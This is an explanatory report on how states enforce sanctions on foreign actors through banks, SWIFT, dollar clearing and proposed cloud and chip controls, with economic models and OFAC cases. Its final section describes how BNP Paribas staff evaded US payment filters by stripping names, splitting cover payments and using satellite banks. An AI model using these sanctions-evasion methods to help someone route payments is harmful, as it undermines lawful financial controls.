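# Enforcement Through Intermediaries: Banks, Clouds, Chips and Payment Systems as Chokepoints over Actors Abroad

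## Why enforcers act on intermediaries instead of the actor itself

Enforcement through intermediaries lets a state act on a person or company it cannot reach. The state finds a firm that the target depends on, usually a bank, and orders it to report on or drop that customer, or frightens it into doing so. The United States has used this method through the banking system for decades, and the European Union has adopted it too. Newer proposals would extend it to cloud providers, chip suppliers and payment companies to try to reach AI systems that can move between countries. So far, this extension consists of proposals, partial precedents and some early rules.

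For example, on 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR's *India’s Nayara Energy condemns EU sanctions as ‘unjust’ attack on Indian sovereignty* (2025). Nayara's only refinery is in Gujarat and mostly serves the Indian market. Refining Russian crude is legal in India, and on the day the sanctions were imposed the foreign ministry said that India does not subscribe to unilateral sanctions, according to ThePrint's *There should be no double standards* (2025). Even so, in August the government-owned State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, stopped handling Nayara's trade and foreign-currency transactions. Jain and Lele (2025), in *European Union sanctions cloud lenders' confidence in Nayara Energy*, described this as a pre-emptive step by a bank with substantial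 operations in the United States and Europe. A senior banker told them, "For the sake of one client, banks can't risk their balance sheet."

Shippers were also avoiding Nayara's port, and Microsoft had suspended services to the company in July, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the bank alone. Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025) reported that by late September sales were recovering with government support, and State Bank of India was itself helping with payments in local currency. Nayara's difficulty was sending money abroad rather than a shortage of cash, since it had begun the year with about $1.2 billion.

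Something similar seems to have happened in China, even though Beijing banned US sanctions on Chinese refineries in May 2026. S&P Global (2026) found that finance remained a bottleneck despite the ban. Days after the ban, Bloomberg News reported that China's financial regulator had told the largest banks to pause new loans to five refineries under US sanctions. The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* noted that Reuters could not verify that report.

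States act on intermediaries because they can often outlaw conduct abroad but not enforce the law there. A parliament can forbid conduct anywhere, but its police and bailiffs can work only on its own territory unless another state lets them in. The state can't imprison someone it doesn't have in custody, or enforce a fine without something to seize. Extradition can sometimes bring the person into custody, but the other government has to agree, and it usually won't if the conduct is legal there. People who do have property within reach can often move it before a judgment arrives. The Chinese refiners were doing roughly this in May 2026. According to S&P Global, those that expected sanctions were already setting up new entities and separate bank accounts.

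A large international bank cannot slip away like that. It has licences, branches and capital in the countries where it operates, and it wants to keep them. (Lawyers and economists call firms in this position gatekeepers.)

The enforcer is the state or agency that wants someone to change their conduct, or wants them cut off. The target is the actor whose conduct is at issue. The intermediary is the firm that supplies the target with something it needs and comes under pressure to report on the target, restrict it or refuse to serve it. Such a service is a chokepoint if few firms supply it and the enforcer can command or threaten those firms. In the Nayara case, the EU was the enforcer, State Bank of India the intermediary and Nayara the target, although the EU's larger aim was to cut the oil revenue that pays for Russia's war in Ukraine.

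A mobile actor is a person, firm or AI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) that can easily move its activity out of the enforcer's territory. Nayara was beyond the enforcer's reach from the start, but it was not a mobile actor because a refinery can't practically be moved.

### How banks in two countries pay each other

Suppose an importer in Nairobi owes a furniture maker in Hanoi $100,000. Their banks have no direct access to the US payment system, so each bank keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York. These are correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another to make payments in a currency or country it can't access directly.

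The Nairobi bank deducts the money from the importer's balance and instructs its New York bank to pay. If the Hanoi bank has its account at the same New York bank, that bank moves $100,000 from the Nairobi bank's balance to the Hanoi bank's. If the Hanoi bank uses a different New York bank, the two New York banks settle with each other first. The Hanoi bank then credits the furniture maker. The banks do all this by changing entries in their books, without moving any cash. A small bank with no account in New York can go through a larger bank that has one, which adds another intermediary.

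The payment thus has two parts, a message and a change in a ledger, and a state can interfere with either. In the case of Rusaviainvest, a Moscow aircraft-parts dealer, the interference was with the ledger. The company sent $1.4 million in three wires to an airline in Uzbekistan under a 2016 contract to buy a used aeroplane. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Challenge to OFAC Blocking Order* recounts how two intermediary banks, JP Morgan Chase and Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas, blocked the money. They did so under regulations of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers American sanctions. Neither the buyer nor the seller was American. Whether US law properly covers such a payment is disputed, but Rusaviainvest lost its challenge in court.

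Payers often don't know which intermediary banks handle their payments. PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) warned chief financial officers that their next sanctions problem may come from a bank they didn't choose.

### Why payments run through so few places

Payers who want to avoid New York mostly can't find another route, even though there are thousands of banks in the world. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) give the best-known explanation in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They treat the world economy as a set of networks made of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. They argue that a few nodes in such networks tend to become hubs with many ties, and that most other nodes depend on those hubs.

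One reason hubs form is that newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has many connections. In the simplest model, the chance that a new node links to node *i* is *k*ᵢ / Σ*k*ⱼ, where *k*ᵢ is the number of ties node *i* already has and the sum runs over all nodes. A bank with 200 ties is then twenty times as likely to gain the next one as a bank with 10. Real networks need not follow this formula exactly, and Farrell and Newman say their argument does not depend on the precise statistical shape. They add that a service becomes more useful as more people use it, and that hubs learn from the traffic they handle. Once a hub exists, a rival has to offer a better service and also persuade many users to leave together.

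Firms built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with authority over a hub can use it for other ends. It can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also limit or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

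For either, the state needs domestic institutions that allow it to act, as well as legal or physical control of the hub. The paper's comparison with the internet helps show why. US agencies could get data from American internet companies. But Washington had committed itself to keeping online commerce largely free of government control, and it saw an open internet as good for American business and diplomacy. It therefore had few tools for making those companies cut other countries off, and was reluctant to use the ones it had.

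This contradicts the older view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who did much to found the study of economic interdependence. They expected networks to have several competing hubs and to become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman make a good case that finance did the opposite, but their evidence is limited to two case histories, which they call a "plausibility probe". The cases show that states have used hubs as weapons, but not how often a hub gives its host state useful leverage. Farrell and Newman also say they would not expect hubs to form where a commodity has many sellers and needs no shared infrastructure.

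Heath (2025), a legal scholar, thinks in *Constructing a global panopticon* that this account gives too little attention to law. Heath uses the same example as Farrell and Newman, the messaging network SWIFT, and argues that legal decisions at critical points made it possible for a state to turn the network into a weapon.

### SWIFT as a source of information

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks but holds no customers' money. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that the New York bank now called Citibank was building, but they came to depend on SWIFT instead. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it; by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year,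 by Farrell and Newman's figures. Law played a part in this growth, as Heath's argument would suggest. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to widen access, which brought in still more institutions.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked the SWIFT network for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. It kept to this position until the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the US Treasury began issuing administrative subpoenas (orders for records that need no judge's approval) under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT was poorly placed to resist because it kept a mirror copy of its data in Virginia. The arrangement stayed secret until *The New York Times* revealed it in June 2006.

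The reach of American subpoenas depended on where SWIFT stored its data. At the beginning of 2010 SWIFT changed its architecture so that messages within Europe stayed in its European centres, as Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains. American subpoenas no longer reached those messages, so Washington had to negotiate. Its agreement with the EU took effect on 1 August 2010 and requires Europol, the EU police agency, to check each American request for data stored in the EU before SWIFT hands anything over, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers*. European governments had a reason to agree because they wanted the intelligence too. The Treasury counts more than 160,930 leads shared with European authorities through December 2022, but it runs the programme itself, and a lead may not prove useful.

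According to the same document, analysts may search the programme's data only for counterterrorism, and only if they already have information linking the subject of the search to terrorism or its financing. They can see only past transactions and cannot stop a payment.

### SWIFT as a gate

Stopping payments took separate decisions, which first affected Iran. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, publicly accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. On 2 February the US Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU, whose law binds SWIFT directly, banned messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them on 17 March. SWIFT's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iran made reconnection one of its main demands in the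 nuclear talks, and its banks began to reconnect in early 2016, after the nuclear deal took effect.

Farrell and Newman see the 2012 SWIFT cutoff of Iranian banks as a joint effort. They doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure, and they think the United States might have struggled against united European opposition. But when the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, it threatened SWIFT again, this time with the EU opposed. SWIFT still cut off major Iranian banks that November, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A credible threat can apparently substitute for legal authority, even when the intermediary's home government opposes the action.

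The EU again took the lead through legislation in Russia's case. On 2 March 2022, six days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it ordered the disconnection of seven Russian banks from SWIFT, effective 12 March. It left out Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Gazprombank because European buyers were paying for Russian energy through them. Sberbank was not disconnected until 14 June, so the enforcers' own reliance on the chokepoint protected one of the most important targets for three months.

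A bank disconnected from SWIFT may still be able to make international payments. SWIFT only carries payment messages, and the bank's correspondent accounts stay open until somebody closes them. Two banks that still trust each other can send instructions through another channel, though more slowly and with a greater risk of error and fraud.

### Reporting, restricting and refusing

An enforcer can ask an intermediary for three things. The mildest is reporting, which SWIFT did under the subpoenas. The intermediary keeps its customer, and the customer may never find out. FATCA, a 2010 US law, requires foreign financial institutions to disclose the accounts of US taxpayers or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States.

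Restricting a customer means continuing to serve it on narrower terms. US rules on Iran allow the Treasury to impose "strict conditions" on a foreign bank's accounts at American banks. These can include capping the size of transactions or allowing only certain kinds, such as personal remittances. OFAC currently uses this power as a threat. On 5 October 2026, it warned foreign banks still doing business with Iran that they risked sanctions.

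Most people think of refusal when they talk about sanctions. Refusal is the main method when American banks stop dollar payments between foreigners, and also under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury bar a foreign bank from correspondent accounts in the United States. Refusal often comes with a duty to report. A US bank that receives an instruction to pay a blocked person should freeze the money and tell the Treasury within 10 business days, according to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

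Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners over dealings that have no connection to the United States. They also aim to make banks refuse business, but these are banks that Washington cannot directly command. The pressure can extend to payments that never leave a country. In October 2025, Serbia's president said that the United States had warned the Serbian central bank about drivers using a domestic payment card at the filling stations of NIS, an oil company under US sanctions (Kekic 2025, *US warns Serbian banks over sanctions breach involving NIS*).

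The mix differs for AI. Proposed duties on cloud providers lean towards reporting and would make them identify their customers, while export controls on chips require suppliers to refuse any shipment that lacks a licence. Payment companies could in principle do all three.

Whichever of these the enforcer wants, the intermediary has to work out who the target is. A nervous bank has little reason to give a customer the benefit of the doubt. Doris Au had sold door locks in Hong Kong for 25 years when her bank, DBS, told her it was closing her business account. She later discovered that a firm with a similar name was on a US trade blacklist, with her warehouse as one of its addresses. "It's totally a mistake," she told The Japan Times. By then the bank had frozen the account, and she had lost her business with foreign suppliers.

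## What makes an intermediary hard to avoid and willing to comply

Domestic law has long made some people answer for misconduct that others commit. An accountant can be liable for a client's fraud, for example, and an employer can face penalties for hiring people who have no right to work. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined one form of this, which he called gatekeeper liability. It applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He argued that it works under four conditions:

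- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoers would rather go elsewhere and the market gives them somewhere to go.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

An enforcer facing a target abroad usually can't punish the target directly, so it has little trouble with the condition about penalties. Banks also rarely have reasons of their own to turn away a profitable customer whose business is legal at home. (Whether that business counts as misconduct at all is often the point in dispute, as it was with Nayara.)

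The condition about market alternatives is much harder to meet. If ten accountants can certify a company's books and nine refuse, the company hires the tenth, and the nine have lost a fee without preventing anything. A single refusal would be enough if only one accountant could do the work. Having more accountants also makes detection more expensive, because the state has to watch all of them, including any who attract business by asking few questions.

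*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) contrasts two ways American regulators use private firms to enforce rules. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could respond by hiring someone else. In a newer practice, regulators make large companies police the firms they do business with. BP, for instance, has to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms. An operator that loses BP's business may not find a comparable customer.

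A bank under pressure to drop a foreign customer is like Facebook's auditor in that the customer pays it. But if few banks can provide the service, the customer can't get much by threatening to leave, and in that respect the bank is like BP.

Gatekeeper liability is difficult to justify even within one country. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that it makes sense only where, combined with liability for the company and the individuals involved, it deters corporate wrongdoing at lower cost than other arrangements would. This test may be easier to meet across borders, because there are fewer alternatives.

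### How much a target loses

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) provides a way to measure how poor the market alternatives to an intermediary have to be to make it hard to avoid. In the paper's model, a powerful country, called a hegemon, controls some of the inputs that foreign firms use. It makes each firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm can meet the hegemon's demand and keep all its inputs, or refuse and lose the ones the hegemon controls.

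The firm accepts the hegemon's demand only if V − T ≥ V°, where V is its profit with full access, T is the cost of meeting the demand, and V° is its profit without the hegemon's inputs. The hegemon can therefore impose a cost of at most V − V°. The paper defines power as this difference in logarithms, log V − log V°, so power is the loss the firm would suffer if the hegemon withdrew access.

V° accounts for the firm buying more from other suppliers, at home or abroad, after it loses access, but not for its country building a new financial system. The estimates therefore describe the medium run, and the effects in the first few weeks could be worse.

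To apply the model to data, Clayton and colleagues use a version with two groups of inputs, finance and everything else:

```
Power_mn = β/(1 − β) × Σ_G Ω_nG × 1/(1 − ς_G)
           × log[1 − Ω_nGR + Ω_nGR × (1 − ω_nGRm)^((ς_G − 1)/(σ_G − 1))]
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- *m* is the hegemon and *n* the target country.
- G stands for a group of inputs, either finance (F) or all other goods and services (M). Σ_G adds up the losses from the two groups.
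- β measures returns to scale. The paper sets it at 0.8, which means that a firm doubling all its inputs gets about 74% more output.
- Ω_nG is the share of firms' spending on inputs that goes to group G.
- Ω_nGR is the share of the spending on group G that goes to foreign suppliers.
- ω_nGRm is the share of that foreign spending that goes to suppliers the hegemon controls. This is the controlled share.
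- σ_G measures how easily buyers switch between foreign suppliers. At a value of 2, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price reduces its relative sales by about 2%.
- ς_G measures how easily buyers switch between foreign suppliers and domestic ones.

In 2019, finance made up 5% of the average country's spending on inputs, and 17% of that finance spending went abroad. The paper sets σ_F at 1.78 and ς_F at half that, 0.89. With these values, the finance part of the formula is 1.818 × log(0.83 + 0.17 × (1 − ω)^−0.141), where ω is the controlled share.

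At a controlled share of 90%, (1 − 0.9)^−0.141 is 1.384. The expression in brackets is then 1.065, and its natural logarithm is 0.0632. Multiplying by 1.818 gives 0.115, or 11.5 log points, a 10.9% fall in profits. The same calculation gives the following results for other shares.

| Controlled share of foreign finance | Effective price of foreign finance after the cutoff | Loss in log points | Fall in profits |
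|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times as high | 3.1 | 3.1% |
| 80% | 7.9 times as high | 7.7 | 7.4% |
| 90% | 19 times as high | 11.5 | 10.9% |
| 99% | 366 times as high | 26.3 | 23.1% |

The target's loss rises faster as control increases because it depends on how much supply is left. Going from 80% to 90% control halves the remaining supply, while going from 90% to 99% cuts it to a tenth, from 10% of the market to 1%. The second column of the table shows the effect on the price of the whole foreign bundle, which rises by a factor of (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)). Profits fall much less than these price rises suggest because most firms in the average country buy their financial services mainly at home and spend little on finance overall.

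These are also losses of profit, which is only part of a country's income. If profits are a fifth of national income, as in one version of the model, a 23.1% fall in profits reduces national income by about 4.6%.

The results depend heavily on σ_F, which is difficult to estimate. If σ_F were 3 instead of 1.78, with ς_F again half of σ_F, the loss would be only 3.1 log points at 90% control and 4.9 at 99%. The 99% figure deserves particular caution because, with the paper's values, the loss becomes infinite as control approaches 100%. The paper acknowledges that a more realistic model would limit the loss.

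### What the United States controls

American suppliers account for 22% of the average country's spending on foreign financial services. A coalition that also includes the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan, Switzerland and several other allies accounts for 78%, and in many countries its share is above 80% or 90%. The formula gives a loss of 1.1 log points in the average country if the United States alone withdraws financial services, and 7.2 if the whole coalition does.

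Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States acting alone could use finance to impose a loss of 4.6 log points on firms in the United Arab Emirates, 3.8 in Mexico, 0.3 in Russia and 0.2 in China. For the coalition, the figures are 26.6, 8.2, 1.9 and 0.6. The financial threat was therefore weak against Russia and China, two of the countries Washington most wanted to influence, even with its allies' help and in 2019, before the largest sanctions on Russia. China's leverage over other countries comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

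The category "financial services" here is broad and includes insurance and pensions. The authors suspect that it hides greater concentration in crucial services such as international payments, which seems likely given how much dollar clearing passes through New York. The data are also patchy. The authors' estimates of American financial power become considerably larger when they use the figures that countries originally reported, without the usual statistical adjustments.

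In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, a June 2026 article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the same three economists argue that a rival supplier with even 10% of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the coercion. American officials often take comfort from China's small share of global finance, which the economists consider a mistake because even a small share can reduce American power.

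The table above partly supports this. A rival that grows from 1% to 10% of the market reduces the average country's loss from 26.3 log points to 11.5, a cut of more than half. Growing from 10% to 20% reduces it by only another 3.8. Still, many firms would presumably give in to avoid a fall of almost 11% in profits. The formula also assumes that the rival can take on new customers without raising its prices and is willing to serve them, but a rival bank that itself needs the dollar system may refuse.

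The article's main example is Russia, which worked to reduce its dependence on Western finance after invading Crimea in 2014. The article credits this with blunting the sanctions of 2022. That claim rests on an estimate that the coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93% to 84%, roughly halving the coalition's financial power over Russia. But another dataset shows the share holding fairly steady, and the research paper's appendix calls the evidence "not conclusive". Rival payment systems have grown, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much that growth protected Russia.

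### Why a controller may gain by holding back

If small rivals do so much damage, a controller has reason not to encourage them. Clayton and colleagues show that a controller can even gain by limiting its demands.

Suppose a country's banks get benefits worth 100 from using a global payment system alongside a domestic one. The domestic system has stayed small because most payments go through the global one, so on its own it would be worth only 50. The controller of the global system can then demand up to 50 from the banks, leaving them with the 50 they would get from the domestic system alone.

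The country's government can anticipate this. If it keeps its banks out of the global system from the start, the domestic system attracts more users and becomes worth 60. The government prefers 60 to 50, so it keeps them out, and the controller gets nothing. Now suppose the controller commits to taking no more than 10% of what the banks gain from full access. The banks can join and keep 90, and the controller collects 10, so both sides do better than without the commitment.

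In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely when the controller makes no such commitment. The paper calls this outcome extreme, and in the more general version countries move away from the controller without necessarily leaving. The paper suggests that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can serve as such commitments, because their rules constrain powerful members too.

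The model's weak point is its assumption that the controller will keep its promise. Nothing in the model would stop the controller from demanding the full 50 once other countries had let their own systems decline. A government that has seen sanctions expand for years might reasonably doubt any new promise of restraint.

### The bank's choice

So far, the party facing the threat has been the one that needs the input. In enforcement through an intermediary, the enforcer threatens a bank to affect the bank's customer, so the bank must also decide whether to comply. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, treats this compliance as voluntary. Foreign banks go along with US secondary sanctions because they value their business with the United States.

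Let π be the profit that a bank expects to make from the target, and A the value of the access it could lose. Let *p* be the probability that the enforcer cuts the bank off if it goes on serving the target. If the bank drops the target, it keeps A. If it continues, it earns π and has a probability of 1 − *p* of keeping A, so it can expect π + (1 − *p*)A. Dropping the target is better when

A > π + (1 − *p*)A, which simplifies to *p*A > π.

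The bank complies when the probability of being cut off times the value of access (A) exceeds its profit from the target (π). This adapts the model's condition V − T ≥ V°, with π as T and A as V − V°. The model has no probability term because a firm that refuses is certain to lose access. The adapted condition includes one because real enforcers miss some violations and decide not to punish others.

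Two invented banks, Harbour Bank and Valley Bank, each expect to earn $10 million from the same target over the next five years. Harbour Bank finances trade around the world, and its access to dollars is worth $2 billion over that period. It should drop the target if *p* is above 10/2,000, or 0.5%. If *p* were 1%, its expected loss would be $20 million, against $10 million in earnings.

Valley Bank lends to local farms and shops, and its access to dollars is worth $4 million. To deter it, the probability of losing that access would have to be 10/4, or 250%, which is impossible. Even if it were certain to lose access, it would give up $4 million to earn $10 million and end up $6 million ahead.

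Valley Bank's freedom may not help the target much, however, because a bank that does almost no dollar business can't offer many dollar payments. It is more useful to a target that can trade in another currency, and some real banks with little to lose have served such targets.

The enforcer can also threaten to withhold something other than dollars. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* attributes much of a hegemon's power to joint threats, which put several relationships at risk at once. If Valley Bank would also lose software that it values at $12 million, A rises to $16 million and the bank complies once *p* exceeds 62.5%. It is hard for an enforcer to make such a high probability believable, but it is at least possible.

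A large bank has a different reason to doubt the threat. In the model, each firm is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by cutting it off. But cutting off Harbour Bank might disrupt American markets and harm American companies, so its directors might expect Washington to hold back. If Washington has a 20% chance of discovering the business and only a 5% chance of then acting, *p* is 1%, which is still twice what it takes to deter the bank.

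Governments that oppose the enforcer can push in the other direction by penalising banks that comply, as China's ban of May 2026 threatened to do. If Harbour Bank faced a $30 million penalty at home for dropping the target, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 2%. This is four times as high but still very low, which may be part of the reason why finance remained difficult for Chinese refiners after the ban. (A home government may also care about the combined effect of many banks giving in, which no single bank has a reason to consider.)

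The same inequality explains why banks so often go further than the enforcer asks. Suppose Harbour Bank makes $20,000 from a small importer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list. The bank does better to close the account if it sees more than a one in 100,000 chance that the importer is the target and that it will lose its access by keeping the account. A proper investigation could easily use up the $20,000. The enforcer spends little to get this extra compliance, while innocent customers like Doris Au, the Hong Kong lock seller, can lose their accounts even if no one at the bank believes they did anything wrong.

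Asking for less can bring in banks that would otherwise refuse. A bank that would never drop a customer might still agree to report on one, because it can keep serving that customer. Its costs are preparing the reports and losing the profit from any customers who leave to avoid being reported on. If these came to $1 million for Valley Bank, it would comply once *p* rose above 25%.

Timing also matters, because a target may need only a few months. A loss that would ruin a target over two years may do it little harm if it has savings, as Nayara did, had advance warning, as some Chinese refiners did, or has nearly finished what it set out to do.

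### The six conditions

These considerations give six conditions for judging whether a service can work as a chokepoint. Most are matters of degree, but a serious failure in any one can defeat the pressure.

1. Need: without the service, the target could not continue the conduct, or would lose more than the conduct is worth to it.
2. Lack of substitutes: the target has no other supplier, at home or abroad, that could provide something close enough at a bearable cost. Even a supplier with a small share of the market may be enough to fail this condition.
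3. Reach over the intermediary: the enforcer can command the firms that supply the service, or can credibly threaten something they value. If important suppliers are in allied countries, the allies have to cooperate.
4. Ability to recognise the target: the intermediary can identify the target at a reasonable cost, including when the target uses another name or a new company. It can do so without dropping large numbers of innocent customers.
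5. Incentive to comply: the probability of punishment times the value of what the intermediary would lose exceeds its profit from the target, plus any penalty at home for complying.
6. Speed of effect: the loss of the service hurts the target before it can finish what it is doing, move elsewhere or build an alternative.

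## Dollar clearing: how a payment between foreigners comes under US law

A dollar payment between two foreign companies usually passes through at least one American bank, because dollar clearing, the settlement of dollar payments between banks, happens mostly through accounts at banks in the United States. The United States treats this as enough to apply its sanctions to the deal, even when the buyer, the seller and the goods are all outside the country. Legal scholars call this claim currency-based jurisdiction.

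Godfrey Phillips India, a tobacco manufacturer in Mumbai, agreed in 2023 to pay $332,500 over one such deal. According to OFAC (2023), a company in Thailand ordered 79,200 kg of tobacco on behalf of a North Korean customer. Godfrey Phillips's staff discussed whether to put North Korea on the shipping documents, and decided to name the Thai company as the customer and China as the destination. The deal's only American connection was that Godfrey Phillips had asked for dollars. Four companies organised in Hong Kong then sent five payments, totalling about $369,000, in July and August 2017. The tobacco was shipped to the Chinese port of Dalian, and the Thai company sent it on to North Korea.

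### The route of one payment

Four of the five payments went to Godfrey Phillips's account at a non-American bank in India, and three US financial institutions cleared them. OFAC did not name the banks, but a payment like this normally follows the same kind of route as the Nairobi importer's payment to Hanoi. The Hong Kong company's bank sends an instruction to the American bank where it has a correspondent account. That bank checks the instruction against sanctions lists before it moves any money. If the Indian bank has its account at a second American bank, the first pays the second through the CHIPS or Fedwire payment system, and the second makes its own checks. The Indian bank then credits Godfrey Phillips.

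Fedwire, which the US Federal Reserve runs, settles each payment separately and immediately by moving money between the two banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve, so the paying bank needs the full amount every time. CHIPS, the Clearing House Interbank Payments System, belongs to a group of large banks and offsets payments against each other so that its members need less cash. If one bank owes another $500 million and is owed $480 million in return, CHIPS can settle everything by moving $20 million. Members put money into CHIPS over Fedwire each morning and use Fedwire again to settle what remains at the end of the day. CHIPS cleared about $1.6 trillion a day in 2014, according to PYMNTS. Fedwire is larger and carried more than $4 trillion on an average day in 2023.

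American banks check these payments because they are liable for what they let through. In October 2026 Bank of America agreed to pay $11.7 million over 475 transactions worth about $14.8 million, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026). One cause was an automated system that chose intermediary banks from an outside vendor's directory, which included Russian banks that OFAC had blocked.

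But the checks depend on what the message contains. Godfrey Phillips had kept North Korea out of its trade documents, and the money came from Hong Kong, so the American banks had little sign of the North Korean connection.

### How the seller broke American law

US regulations forbid American banks to export financial services to North Korea, or to facilitate exports of goods there. The banks unknowingly broke this rule when they cleared the payments. Godfrey Phillips was not an American company, and the rule didn't bind it directly. OFAC argued that the company had caused the banks to break the rule by directing the Hong Kong companies to pay in dollars.

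The legal authority for this comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act lets the president declare a national emergency and then restrict transactions that involve persons or property under US jurisdiction. Section 1705 penalises anyone who violates these restrictions and, since 2007, anyone who causes a violation. Either is a crime if done wilfully, but OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

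The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. Godfrey Phillips's payments were small, so the fixed sum, then $356,579, applied to each of its five violations, for a maximum of $1,782,895. OFAC judged the case "non-egregious", which lowered the starting figure to $475,000. It then took off 30%, partly because the company had cooperated and set up a compliance programme. The final penalty was still about 90% of the tobacco's sale price.

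The fifth payment is legally slightly different from the others because it went to the Indian branch of an American bank. A branch is part of the bank, so US law binds it wherever it is.

### From banks to other companies

In 2017, OFAC penalised CSE Global, a technology group in Singapore, and its subsidiary TransTel purely for using dollars. Akin Gump's *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction of U.S. Sanctions* identifies this as the first such penalty for a foreign company outside finance; the earlier ones were against banks.

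TransTel had contracts to install telecommunications equipment for energy projects in Iran. In April 2012, at the request of TransTel's bank in Singapore, TransTel and CSE Global promised in writing not to route any Iran-related business through the bank. TransTel began breaking that promise less than two months later. By March 2013 it had sent 104 dollar transfers, worth $11.1 million, to suppliers on the Iranian projects, and none of the payment messages mentioned Iran. The companies settled for $12 million, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017). A legal commentary on the case, *OFAC civil penalty web post CSE Global Limited and CSE TransTel*, notes that this was the first such announcement in which OFAC said explicitly that it relied on the ban on causing violations, which has no territorial limit.

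Export Law Blog's *Touch a U.S. Dollar Anywhere, Go Directly to U.S. Jail* (2017) objected that Singapore has its own system for clearing dollars. Suppose a Singapore bank pays out $200,000 in a day, $10,000 of it for an Iranian project, and receives $100,000. It settles only the $100,000 difference through its account in the United States. The American bank then moves a single sum that reflects many transactions, almost all unrelated to Iran, which is hard to call a service exported to Iran. The argument is good if TransTel's money moved that way. OFAC stated that all 104 transfers went through the United States, and because the companies settled, no court examined the question.

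OFAC has pursued payments that American banks never handled individually. British Arab Commercial Bank, in London, settled for $4 million in 2019 over its business with Sudan. It made the Sudanese payments from a dollar account at a bank outside the United States, but refilled that account with large transfers that passed through American banks. OFAC counted 72 of these transfers, worth about $190 million, as apparent violations. The American banks only supplied dollars for payments that other banks made, but the transfers had a closer link to the sanctioned country than a Singapore bank's daily balance would, because the account existed for Sudanese business.

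If payer and payee have dollar accounts at the same foreign bank, that bank can make the payment by changing two entries in its books, without involving an American bank. The term "currency-based jurisdiction" is therefore slightly misleading, because clearing gives OFAC its basis for jurisdiction, rather than the use of dollars.

### BNP Paribas

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, used that gap and several others for years. In 2014 it admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the United States for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Cuba and Iran. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, no global bank had previously pleaded guilty to sanctions violations on this scale.

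Most of the money was Sudanese. In 1997, shortly after the US imposed an embargo on Sudan, BNP's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent bank of a bank owned by the Sudanese government. That bank told Sudan's other large banks to use BNP Geneva too. By 2006 BNP Geneva was managing letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay for traded goods, for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90% of these letters of credit were in dollars. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which BNP accepted as true.

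American banks use filters that search payment messages for the names of embargoed countries and listed people or companies. BNP's employees got past the filters in four main ways.

- They left out names. One client's instruction was to pay "without mentioning our name", and staff stamped such orders "ATTENTION: US EMBARGO".
- They used cover payments, which split the instruction in two. One message, with the customers' details, went straight to the recipient's bank. The other, which moved the money through New York, showed only the banks.
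- They used "satellite banks". A Sudanese bank would first transfer dollars to another foreign bank's account at BNP Geneva, which needed no American bank. A day or two later the other bank would send the same amount to the real recipient through New York. The American bank saw a payment from, say, an Arab bank with no visible link to Sudan.
- From 2004 they sent most of the Sudanese payments through an unrelated American bank instead of BNP's own New York branch.

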